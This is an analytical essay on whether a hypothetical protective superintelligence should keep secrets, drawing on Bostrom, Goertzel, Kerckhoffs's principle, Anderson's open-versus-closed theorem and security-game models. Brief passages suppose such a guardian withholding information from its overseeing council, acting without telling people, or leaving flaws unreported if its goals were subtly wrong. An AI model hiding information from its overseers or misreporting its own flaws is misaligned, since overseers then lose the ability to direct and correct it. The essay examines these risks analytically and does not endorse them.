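# Whether a protective superintelligence needs secrecy

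## What a guardian AI would do, and what it might hide

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, that would protect humanity from catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or hostile AI. Nobody has built one. The proposal comes from writers on existential risk, the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, who doubt that human institutions are quick or united enough to provide this protection. A guardian would have to know a great deal about dangerous technologies and the people who might misuse them, and some of that knowledge would be useful to those people. The guardian's purpose is the first thing that determines what it would have to hide, from whom and for how long.

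### Why anyone wants a guardian

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines a history in which atomic bombs are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his version, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough, and the physicist Leo Szilard realises this in 1933. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but explaining why would spread the secret, and few of them will listen without an explanation. A government ban on nuclear physics also fails, because some of the physicists shut out of their field guess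 the reason for it. Foreign scientists discover the method on their own. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

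When mass destruction becomes easy, most of the danger comes from the few people with apocalyptic motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, or over eight thousand people in a population of eight billion. He worries more about biological weapons than nuclear ones. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear device in a year, but if the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, only one team anywhere would need to succeed to cause that many deaths.

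Bostrom sees two remaining remedies, policing that intercepts such acts before they happen and global governance strong enough to bind states. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs interpret the feeds, and officers respond to alarms. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, a dominant superpower able to impose protection on everyone else would also suffice. Bostrom grants that a world government would be a single point of failure. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

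In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has seen no data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, and he worries that reasoning from extreme cases makes bad policy. The missing trend is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's conditional claim, since one new discovery could break any trend. But for the same reason, past data are little help in deciding how much liberty to give up for protection.

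Secrecy affects the debate over a guardian AI before one exists. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. The most direct way to prove that such recipes exist would be to describe one, which sensible people hesitate to do. The public might therefore have to judge the need for a guardian without seeing the best evidence for it.

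### From world police to AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) describes an AI built to protect humanity. It would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include blocking technologies that threaten its mission, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence.

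Goertzel argues for an AI nanny that would give humans more time. He starts from five premises: nobody can feasibly halt technology; destruction takes less and less skill and money; humans are losing the ability to monitor what others build; a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable; and a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence. The last premise is the weakest. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems it is supposed to postpone.

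The nanny in Goertzel's sketch would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would reject if they were told of it beforehand. Because this condition is hypothetical, the nanny could satisfy it by estimating what people would think, and then act without telling anyone. Goertzel also considers the fear that the developers would build in a secret override so that the nanny obeyed only them. He answers that outsiders who suspected this might capture and torture the developers to get the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would lower the odds of a secret override. He therefore wants the nanny built openly, but says little about how open its daily work should be.

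Later proposals on internet forums describe a "guardian AI" that would do more than a nanny. Once researchers can make an AI reliably do what people intend and governments have agreed on how to control it, the system would have authority over the whole world and would predict and prevent every existential risk.

### One guardian, eight possible secrets

Suppose a council of states sets up a narrower guardian to watch for engineered pathogens worldwide. It reads the orders that laboratories place with DNA manufacturers, the logs of laboratory instruments, and genetic sequences from hospitals and sewage works. It works out which changes would make a virus spread faster or kill more people. When it detects a possible threat, it can hold a shipment, send officers to a laboratory or warn health ministries. Bostrom lists milder human versions of several of these measures, such as leaving DNA synthesis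 to a few closely monitored providers.

The council members are the guardian's principals, the people or institutions entitled to direct it. An attacker is any human or AI trying to cause a catastrophe or defeat the guardian. Inspectors are outside the guardian's chain of command and are allowed to see information that the public is not.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate decisions. A guardian AI calls for a different list because, besides being software, it would act on the world every day.

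| What a guardian could hide | In the case of the pathogen guardian |
|---|---|
| Its existence | Whether any such system watches laboratories at all |
| Its charter (goals and rules) | Which research it may stop, and on what evidence |
| Who its principals are | Which governments or officials can give it orders |
| Its design and weights | The software and the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, from which a thief could run a copy |
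| Its keys and daily schedules | Its access codes, and the sewage works it will sample tomorrow |
| Its knowledge of threats | The mutations that would make a virus deadlier, and the groups it suspects |
| Its data about people | Patients' genomes, researchers' purchases |
| The record of its actions | Every shipment it held and every laboratory it raided by mistake |

Each of the eight raises a separate question for attackers, the public, inspectors and principals, which makes thirty-two questions. These questions are related. Attackers read the news, so the guardian must usually keep from the public whatever it must keep from attackers. Inspectors can examine tomorrow's sampling plan on the public's behalf without publishing it, but one of them might leak it or work for an attacker.

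A guardian that hides information from its principals is deciding what the people in charge of it may know. A council can withhold the sampling plan from newspapers and still direct the guardian, but if the guardian withholds the plan from the council, it has partly escaped the council's direction, even if its reasons are good.

### Secrecy and its neighbours

In a passage reproduced in Lee's *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching someone. By this definition, people can be unaware of something about a guardian without the guardian keeping it secret. Bok presumes that lying is wrong, but she does not presume this of secrecy. Secrecy can still conflict with privacy, which she defines as protection from unwanted access by others. For example, a hospital patient whose genome the guardian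 reads has a claim to privacy, but the patient can't defend that claim if the guardian keeps secret that it reads genomes at all.

The public might not understand why a guardian AI acted even if it hid nothing. It could publish its complete reasons for holding a shipment, and no biologist alive might be able to follow them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. That assumption fails under a superintelligent authority, and Rost thinks better institutions alone would not restore reasons that citizens can understand. If Rost is right, even full disclosure might not make a guardian's conduct understandable, and the case for openness has to rest on a more modest benefit.

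Classification is a formal rule that restricts who may see information and penalizes disclosure. The United States runs the best-known system. David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, reports 23,421,098 classification activities by federal agencies in fiscal year 2008. A published executive order sets out the rules, so anyone can read how officials classify information without learning what they classified. A guardian AI could keep secrets without any such rule, by never mentioning them.

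### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen, a legal scholar, builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow if outsiders know it exists but don't know its content, and deep if they don't know it exists. If the council announces that the guardian keeps a list of suspect laboratories but refuses to publish it, the list is a shallow secret. Journalists can ask about it and courts can demand it. If nobody outside the project knows the list exists, it is a deep secret, and no journalist or court will ask for it.

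Most cases fall in between, and Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people, how much they know, and how soon they find out. Suppose the guardian begins to trace infections through the sewers to individual households. The secret is very deep if only six engineers know. It is shallower if two of the six are instead a lawyer and a public-health doctor, whose duties may lead them to object. It is shallower still if the public knows that the guardian tests sewage but not how precisely it can trace infections. It is also shallower if people hear of the plan before it starts, when they can still influence it, than if they hear a year afterwards.

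Public rules about secrecy do not make every secret shallow. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was hiding military plans, and most would have approved, but hardly anyone imagined that it was conducting radiation experiments on people. Pozen argues that a general permission for secrecy alerts people only to the kinds of secrets they expect it to cover. Voters who accept that a pathogen guardian will hide its list of suspects have not agreed that it may release harmless microbes in a subway to study how a real attack would spread.

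Pozen finds good arguments for some state secrets and much weaker ones for deep secrets. His cases all involve human officials. Unlike a human agency, a guardian AI could run a programme that no human knows about, so there would be no uneasy employee to leak it. One deep secret can also make other items in the table of eight deep secrets, because if people don't know the guardian exists, they can't know there is anything else about it to ask.

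### Three positions, and an early argument between two of them

One position is that a guardian needs secrecy, because revealing its methods and knowledge would help attackers. Another is that it must be open, because people cannot trust or correct a power they cannot see. A third is that the rules should be public while some of what they cover stays secret. Everyone could know the charter, the principals, and what kinds of thing the guardian may hide, but not tomorrow's schedule or the recipe for a virus.

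Nobody has yet had to make this choice for a real guardian AI, but people have argued for both of the starker positions about advanced AI projects. In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI and said it would make its work available to everyone. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a widely read blog post, replied with a parable. Well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts and post the instructions to every household. A slight error in assembling the bomb is enough to destroy a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

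In the argument behind the parable, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral are racing to build a superintelligent AI. Dr. Good will test hers for years before switching it on, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download her work and skip the testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon a superintelligence is switched on. Alexander says the conclusion holds only if progress from modest to superhuman AI is fast and control is hard. If progress is slow and control is easy, he accepts that openness has the advantage of stopping any one owner of AI from gaining too much power.

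In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) disputed the assumption of speed. He argued that the first human-level systems would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and would have to learn by interacting with the world, so a secret project would be hard to conceal and governments could stop it. Hibbard's later piece on the Asilomar AI Principles adds that published algorithms are of limited use to bad actors, who mostly lack data. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good, since Volkswagen had used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did. Hibbard was defending a petition. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Goertzel, who proposed the AI nanny, and others, makes the petition's case that the world's programmers should be able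 to search AI systems for flaws, and that the public should be able to see when an AI is manipulating them.

Alexander and Hibbard disagree less than it seems, because their best arguments concern different rows of the table. Alexander's is about design and weights, and it gives no reason to hide what Dr. Good's system is for or whom it serves. Hibbard's Volkswagen case is about purpose and conduct. They do disagree about publishing the code. Hibbard's position there relies on someone catching Dr. Amoral in time, which he expects AI to be good at. A system that finds and helps to stop dangerous secret projects is already doing part of a guardian's work. Both were writing about a race to build AI. A guardian strong enough to halt its rivals would have less to fear from losing such a race, though a stolen copy of it would still be dangerous.

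Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, had put a middle view to Hibbard in the discussion thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), the day before he replied to Alexander. She agreed that people should know what AI is used for and how it works, but thought it dangerous to release the code of advanced systems. That August, in *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed that developers publish the code that defines a system's objective and withhold the code that pursues it. Outsiders could then judge whether the goal suits society without being able to run the system. She conceded that it is hard to verify how much of its technical information a company has shared.

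## Whether hiding a defence's design makes it stronger

The usual reason for withholding code, as Krakovna proposed to do with part of it, is security. Applied to a guardian, the argument has three premises:

1. Attackers who know a defence's design can search it for flaws.
2. Attackers who do not know the design have to probe the working system.
3. Probing costs attackers something, or gives them away.

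It is supposed to follow that the council should hide the guardian's design.

The first premise is true. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend transparency but accept that hiding how a system works can help protect it. If engineers build in every protection they know of and then keep the design secret, attackers have to work out how the system operates before they can look for weaknesses. Only a perfectly secure system would gain nothing from this secrecy, and nobody knows how to build one.

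The second premise leaves out theft and bribery. Hundreds of engineers might know a guardian's design, and attackers would need to bribe or steal from only one of them. The third premise is true of a fortress, but not of a program that attackers can run on their own computers. Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because hiding the design also keeps friendly experts from searching it for flaws, and some of the flaws they would have reported will still be there when attackers arrive.

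### Keys and designs

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) traces the case against hidden designs to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and that its theft by the enemy should cause no trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, assumed that "the enemy knows the system", and *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) notes that cryptographers still follow this maxim.

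The principle depends on the difference between a key, such as one of the guardian's access codes, and the guardian's design. The council can replace a stolen code in minutes, so the thief gains very little, but it can't replace a stolen design without building a different guardian. A design is also known to more people, because everyone who works on it has to see it, while few people need to know a key. Engineers can calculate a key's strength from the number of possible values an attacker has to try, which is about 3.4 × 10^38 for a random 128-bit key, but nobody can calculate how long a design will stay secret.

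Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the guardian's security should not depend on keeping its weights secret, since replacing them might mean training the system again. But a thief who had the weights could run a private copy and practise attacks on it without anyone noticing. Attackers could study a published description of the design, but it would not give them a copy to practise on.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to plan for the design leaking, but not to publish it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) points out that Allied mathematicians could make progress against Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, only after spies had learned enough about how it worked. He allows that people who want more security than a public algorithm provides might hide both the algorithm and the key. Ordinary internet users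 can't do this, because strangers need a shared, known system to exchange messages.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire asked why soldiers hide their defences while programmers insist that there is no security through obscurity. His main example is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. If the first trespasser survives or has friends watching, the next one will avoid it. Once somebody posts a map on the internet, the pit is useless. The owner can recover the advantage by filling it in and digging another in an unpredictable place.

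Whether hiding helps therefore depends on how many attacks are possible, how much attackers learn from each, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Changing a password, like moving the pit, means that what attackers learned before no longer helps them.

Computer attacks usually take little effort to repeat. When Swire wrote, the American military reported over 10,000 attacks on its computers every month. He imagines a programmer who sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways into a program, each of which permanently freezes the copy being attacked. A hacker with one copy has an eleven in twelve chance of losing it. A hacker with twelve copies is certain to get in, and can then tell everyone else how. Aitel (2004) argued in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, part of an exchange with Swire on a security mailing list, that a single copy is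 enough because hackers can run a program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they may not be able to when it runs on somebody else's system. A guardian would run on its owners' machines, so Swire's reply applies to it until somebody steals the weights.

| | Firewall | Military base | Pathogen guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible attacks | Thousands, at almost no cost | Few, each risking lives | Many small probes, but perhaps only one release of a virus |
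| What attackers learn | Whether each probe got through | Little, if the trap kills the scout | Which orders it holds, but little about hidden sensors |
| Sharing | Instant | Slow, for most of history | Instant, unless the attackers work alone |
| Changing the defence | New keys and repairs | New traps | New keys, rules and schedules, but not a new basic design |

The guardian's screening of DNA orders resembles the firewall. Attackers would see which orders it held, share their results and gradually infer the rule, so hiding the rule would gain the council some time at most. Its sewage tests are closer to a hidden camera, which Swire treats separately from the pit. People discover a pit when someone falls in, but a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing. The defender can still reveal the camera by acting on what it records. British intelligence faced this risk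 after codebreakers read the German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. It made the leak seem to come from inside the Mexican government, and Germany kept using the code.

The release of a lethal virus would be a first attack, and possibly the last. This favours hiding the defence's design, because attackers can't rehearse against the whole system. Swire makes the same point about an electric grid with several control centres, where only a full attack would reveal which of them an attacker has to knock out. But he also favours openness because attacks teach defenders where they are weak, which helps only if the defenders survive. A software company can learn about a flaw from a break-in and repair it. A guardian that can't allow a single break-in has to find its flaws another way, so help from friendly outsiders is more useful to it than to the software company.

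Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the two-by-two scheme that Swire later developed from his model. The scheme classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: a software flaw that attackers would find anyway and outside programmers could fix |
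| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a gap in the sewage network that no outsider can close | Information sharing: a new way of slipping past DNA screening, which every manufacturer needs to know about |

The four cases in the table come from Swire, but the examples are about the guardian. He concludes that secrecy suits organisations that can identify their own defenders and order them to act, as an army can. Disclosure does more good when the defenders are many strangers whom nobody can reach privately. The guardian can identify and command its own machines, but this is less true of the thousands of laboratories and hospitals it relies on.

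In the review *Swire on Disclosure*, the security engineer Shostack (2004) admires Swire's scheme but thinks that estimating how much attackers learn from each attack is much harder than Swire allows. Defenders who guess too low assume that a flaw will take weeks to find, and make bad decisions as a result. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. The evidence is better on the effects of publishing a particular flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with others disclosed to a limited group, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. However, a known flaw is about the most useful thing an attacker can be given, while a design helps only those who can find the flaws in it.

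### Why openness might make no difference

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that, under certain assumptions, a system is equally secure whether it is open or closed. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from reliability growth theory, the mathematics of how software improves as people test it and remove bugs.

Suppose bug i causes a failure with probability E_i on each random test. The chance that nobody has found it after t tests is about e^(−E_i t), and until it is found it adds E_i to the chance that the next test fails. The failure rate after t tests is therefore the sum of E_i × e^(−E_i t) over all the bugs. Bugs that often cause failures drop out of this sum early, and extremely rare ones add almost nothing, so most of it comes from bugs that cause a failure about once in t tests. In a large system with many independent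 bugs, the sum is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

Suppose hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders had already finished their t tests with the code in view, attackers who can't see it succeed at a rate of K/(λt), so hiding it makes the system λ times safer. But if the defenders also had to test without seeing the code, their t tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests with it. The attackers' success rate is then K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t, the same as if the code had not been hidden, because hiding it slowed both sides equally.

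Take K = 1, defenders who test for 10,000 hours, and a published design that makes bugs ten times easier to find.

| Who can see the design | What the defenders' testing is worth, in hours with the design in view | Attackers' average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 1,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Only the defenders | 10,000 | 100,000 hours |
| Only the attackers, after a theft | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |

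A guardian with a hidden design looks most like the third row, since its builders would be able to see the design when they tested it. Anderson doubts that this advantage lasts for commercial software, where a few dozen insiders test a product for months and tens of thousands of outsiders then use trial versions without seeing the code. Even if the hidden code makes the outsiders a hundred times less efficient, they soon accomplish more testing than the insiders did. This argument depends on a large number of trial users, which a guardian would not have.

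The same formula gives the point at which publishing a guardian's design becomes safer than hiding it. If insiders have tested the design for t hours and outsiders who could see it would add u hours, publishing leaves attackers with a success rate of K/(t + u), and hiding leaves them with K/(λt). With λ at ten, publishing is safer only if u is more than nine times t. A superintelligent guardian might test itself for so many hours that outsiders could never add nine times as many, in which case hiding its design would be safer on Anderson's assumptions.

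The defence would still need a great deal of testing. With K at 1, holding attackers to about a 1 per cent chance of success over 100,000 hours of searching takes 10 million hours of testing if the design is public and 1 million if only the defenders can see it.

Anderson's theorem assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people come across them at random, and that defenders fix each one as soon as they find it. The theorem is useful for showing which departures from these conditions matter, and Anderson never meant it as a claim that openness is irrelevant. He compares it to a result in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same amount of money on average, although governments raised very different sums from selling radio spectrum under slightly different rules.

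Some departures favour openness. Programmers may take more care over code that others will read, which lowers K, and users of open systems may be better at reporting faults. Anderson observed that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users, so it should have been ten to twenty times as reliable if reliability depended only on testing time. He inferred that Linux began with better code or was tested better.

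There are also reasons to hide a design. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, hackers can quickly check whether it works on open code, but may need much longer with closed code. Opening a system also brings its owner many bug reports at once, and repairs take time. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them.

Correlated bugs are a particular danger for a defence that few people have examined. Banks protected cash machine PINs with cryptographic processors whose fairly obscure design attracted little outside attention for most of two decades, so the lack of published attacks was very weak evidence that they were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

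Testers also differ in how hard they try. Anderson finds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. In the early 1990s Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who had no legal way to watch it, worked hard to break the encryption. A guardian testing itself is an extreme case of the in-house evaluator. It might work for millions of hours and still miss flaws that its own way of thinking leads it to overlook. Those hours would not count in the formula, which includes only searches that could find the flaw. If the guardian's goals were subtly wrong, it might also not want to report that.

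### Who bothers to look

Anderson treats the amount of searching as given. Park and Park instead ask who would choose to search, in what they describe as the first game-theoretic analysis of security by obscurity. Their simplest model has two searchers and two systems, one open and one closed. Good searchers report the flaws they find, and bad searchers exploit or sell them. Examining the closed system lowers a searcher's payoff, while examining the open one does not. Bad searchers gain more from a flaw, as they usually do in practice. Criminals can extort millions, while an honest researcher may get a modest payment and some professional credit.

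Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 3 to a good one, and examining the closed system is worthwhile only if the flaw is worth more than 4. Good searchers will not examine it, but some bad ones will, especially if many people are already searching the open system. Hiding the design therefore deters the good searchers its owner wanted, and anyone who finds a flaw in the closed system is bad, even if most searchers are good.

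Park and Park prove a version of this for many searchers of varying skill and motivation. If there are enough searchers, and bad ones are more common among the most strongly motivated, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. The number need not be enormous, because if an average of five searchers pick a system, the chance that nobody picks it is below 0.7 per cent. The result can fail if examining an open system takes everyone some effort, although Park and Park expect it to hold in practice. In the two-searcher model, it can also fail if the closed system takes so much effort to examine that even bad searchers stay away.

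Park and Park's assumption about motives fits a guardian at least as well as a bank, because the people Bostrom describes as beyond deterrence would endure almost anything to defeat a guardian. But Park and Park also assume that a closed system is equally hard for good and bad searchers to examine. A council could make it easier for vetted researchers by giving them the design and paying them to attack it, while keeping it secret from everyone else. The difficulty would then deter few of the people who report flaws, and the argument against a closed design would be much weaker. The remaining risk would be that one of the researchers leaks the design.

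### Attackers with limits

Pavlovic argues that cryptographers have been too quick to dismiss obscurity. Shannon designed for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman assumed limited computing power instead, and modern cryptography grew out of that change. Yet cryptographers still assume that the attacker will find any practical program that can break a system, which makes the attacker, in Pavlovic's words, "an omnipotent programmer".

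Real attackers are limited in what they can work out and write, and Pavlovic thinks defenders could exploit this the way encryption exploits limits on computing. He hopes for "one-way programming", like calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In 2011 this was a research idea, not a usable method.

His other argument concerns what defenders know about attackers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, attackers may probe the system as much as they like, while the defenders learn nothing about them. At the wall of a fortress this favours the attackers, who need only one way in while the defenders have to guard them all. Inside the wall the defenders have the advantage, because they need to spot only one telltale mark on an intruder, as an immune system does, while the intruder has to conceal every one. For a guardian, this is a better argument for secrecy than the one about design,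 because attackers who learn which purchases make the guardian suspicious can avoid them, and the council can't solve that by fixing a bug.

The value of obscurity depends on how limited attackers are, and AI is changing that. In April 2026 Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, closed its source code after five years. In the announcement, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Pumfleet, gives security against AI-driven attacks as the only reason. Slashdot quoted an estimate from Huzaifa Ahmad, the head of the security company Hex Security, that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed-source ones. This is in effect an estimate of Anderson's λ, and it isn't far from the three to five he quotes for mature systems. However, it comes from a company that sells security. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't settle whether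 to close the code, because defenders can use the same AI to examine the same code.

British public bodies disagreed over whether to keep their code open by default. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) reported that NHS England had told staff to make all its code private by default from 11 May. On 14 May the Government Digital Service advised keeping public code open by default. *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Willison, 2026) quotes the Service's reasons, which include the cost of closing everything and the loss of scrutiny.

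Anderson assumes that defenders fix bugs as soon as they find them, which AI has made less realistic. Park and Park describe a growing backlog, because AI finds flaws faster than human developers can check and repair them. OpenUK reports the related argument that attackers can now use a published repair to build a working attack within hours, before most users have installed the repair. While defenders are behind, each disclosed flaw helps attackers first. A guardian that repaired itself as quickly as it found flaws would have no backlog, but the laboratories and hospitals connected to it might still have one.

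### What a guardian could publish about its defences

Hall, Mundahl and Park object to relying on obscurity because it is risky and can give a false sense of security. They accept it as one measure among many, and they don't think the security community's principles require anyone to disclose every detail. By this reasoning, an AI developer may withhold a model's weights but can't offer the withholding as evidence that the model is safe. A council that hid its guardian's design would still have to show that the guardian could withstand a leak of that design.

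Outsiders may not need a defence's full design to judge how strong it is. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge companies to publish their threat models, which list what could go wrong with a system and what its designers have done about it. Even people with all the source code, they argue, have to reconstruct this list before they can search sensibly for flaws, which may be why open code gets less useful scrutiny than its advocates expect. When Apple and Google were designing their system for warning people of exposure to COVID-19, many critics attacked designs they had only imagined. After the companies published a list of risks and protections, critics could argue about the real design.

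For an AI whose weights no human can read, such a list would tell the public more than the weights would, and it would be much less useful to a thief. Kohnfelder and Shostack expect companies to edit their internal versions before release, and a guardian's council would have to do the same. It could name the threats it had considered and describe the protections in general terms, but it would have to leave out any known gap it could not yet close, because publishing that would help only attackers.

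## Hidden schedules, visible deterrents and the fears of rivals

A council could publish how its guardian chooses which sewage works to test but keep tomorrow's list secret. It could use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to work out how much it gains by hiding the method and how much by hiding the list.

### Two teams and four towns

In a security game, a defender has fewer patrols than targets, and an attacker picks one target. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, the defender might roll dice each morning to decide where the patrols go.

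Suppose the pathogen guardian has two sampling teams and four equally large towns to watch. An attacker will release a virus in one town, and the guardian stops the outbreak only if a team is sampling there that day. There are six possible pairs of towns. Every morning the guardian picks one pair at random and sends a team to each town in it, so it covers each town half the time.

If the council publishes this policy, the attacker has a 1/2 chance of success in any town. If someone leaks today's schedule, the attacker goes to an uncovered town and is certain to succeed. Hiding the policy as well as the schedule gains the council nothing, because two of the four towns have a team on any given day, however the guardian chose them, and an attacker who knows nothing can pick a town at random and succeed half the time.

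This game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one side gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player game of this kind with a finite number of moves, each side has a mixed strategy that guarantees it the best result it can force, even if the opponent knows the probabilities. A side can therefore publish its probabilities without worsening that guaranteed result. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the day's random draw as the key that must stay secret.

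A hidden policy can still help against attackers who reason badly. If the guardian were sure that they would attack the first town, it could secretly keep a team there every day. But that would leave one team for the other three towns, and an attacker who guessed this and attacked one of them would succeed two times in three.

### When a public promise helps

Many of the people a guardian watches don't want a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory saves 1 unit of money a day by ignoring a safety rule and loses 9 if the guardian visits and finds out. A visit costs the guardian 1 unit. A breach does 10 units of harm unless the guardian finds it.

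If neither side can commit in advance, the laboratory won't always obey. If it did, the guardian would save money by stopping its visits, and the laboratory would start to cheat. In the only stable outcome, the guardian visits on one day in ten and the laboratory cheats on one day in ten, at an average cost to the guardian of 1 unit a day. If the guardian instead publicly commits to visiting slightly more often, the laboratory no longer gains by cheating, so it obeys, and the guardian spends only about 0.1 units a day on visits.

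Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general version of this for two players. If a leader commits to a mixed strategy and the other player then makes the best reply, the leader does at least as well in equilibrium as when both choose at once. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so the result applies to a guardian only where the guardian can treat each laboratory separately. The laboratory must also believe the guardian's commitment, since the guardian will always be tempted to skip a visit to a laboratory that is behaving well.

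### Hiding the number of patrols

Everyone in the four-town example knew there were two teams. Guo, An and colleagues show in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* that a defender can gain by hiding how many patrols it has. In their example, a police station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. It guards three districts, and loses 12 if an attack succeeds in either of the first two and 2 if one succeeds in the third.

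On a day with two patrols, a station that discloses both has to spread them across all three districts, and it loses 1.5 on average. If it puts the second patrol in plain clothes, the attacker sees one patrol and can't tell whether there is another. Attacking one of the valuable districts still looks best to the attacker, but the station has covered both of them, so it loses nothing. On days with one patrol, it loses 6 under either policy.

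The result reverses when the two sides' interests are less opposed. If the police gain 8 by catching someone in the third district, they do better by announcing a policy that draws the attacker there. They then gain 0.5 on a two-patrol day, compared with 0 if they hide the second patrol. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy about numbers is worth most when the game is close to zero-sum.

Someone trying to kill as many people as possible is playing close to a zero-sum game with the guardian, while a careless laboratory is not. The council could deal with both by publishing a minimum number of visits and hiding any teams beyond it. Guo and colleagues' model fits this policy well, because its defender can reveal fewer patrols than it has but never more.

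### Leaks and observers

An attacker can learn part of a schedule without stealing all of it, for example by living beside one sewage works and seeing whether a team turns up. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, found that the damage from such a leak depends on how the defender randomises. In their example, two patrols guard four targets of unequal value, and the attacker learns whether the first target has a patrol. The table compares their results with the same calculation for the four towns.

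| How the defender places two patrols | Attacker's chance in the four-town example | Defender's average score in Xu and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with nobody watching | 1/2 | 0 |
| One of two fixed pairs of targets, with one target watched | 1 | −4/3 |
| Any of the six pairs, with one target watched | 5/6 | −8/9 |
| Always at the watched target, with the other patrol rotating | 2/3 | −1/3 |

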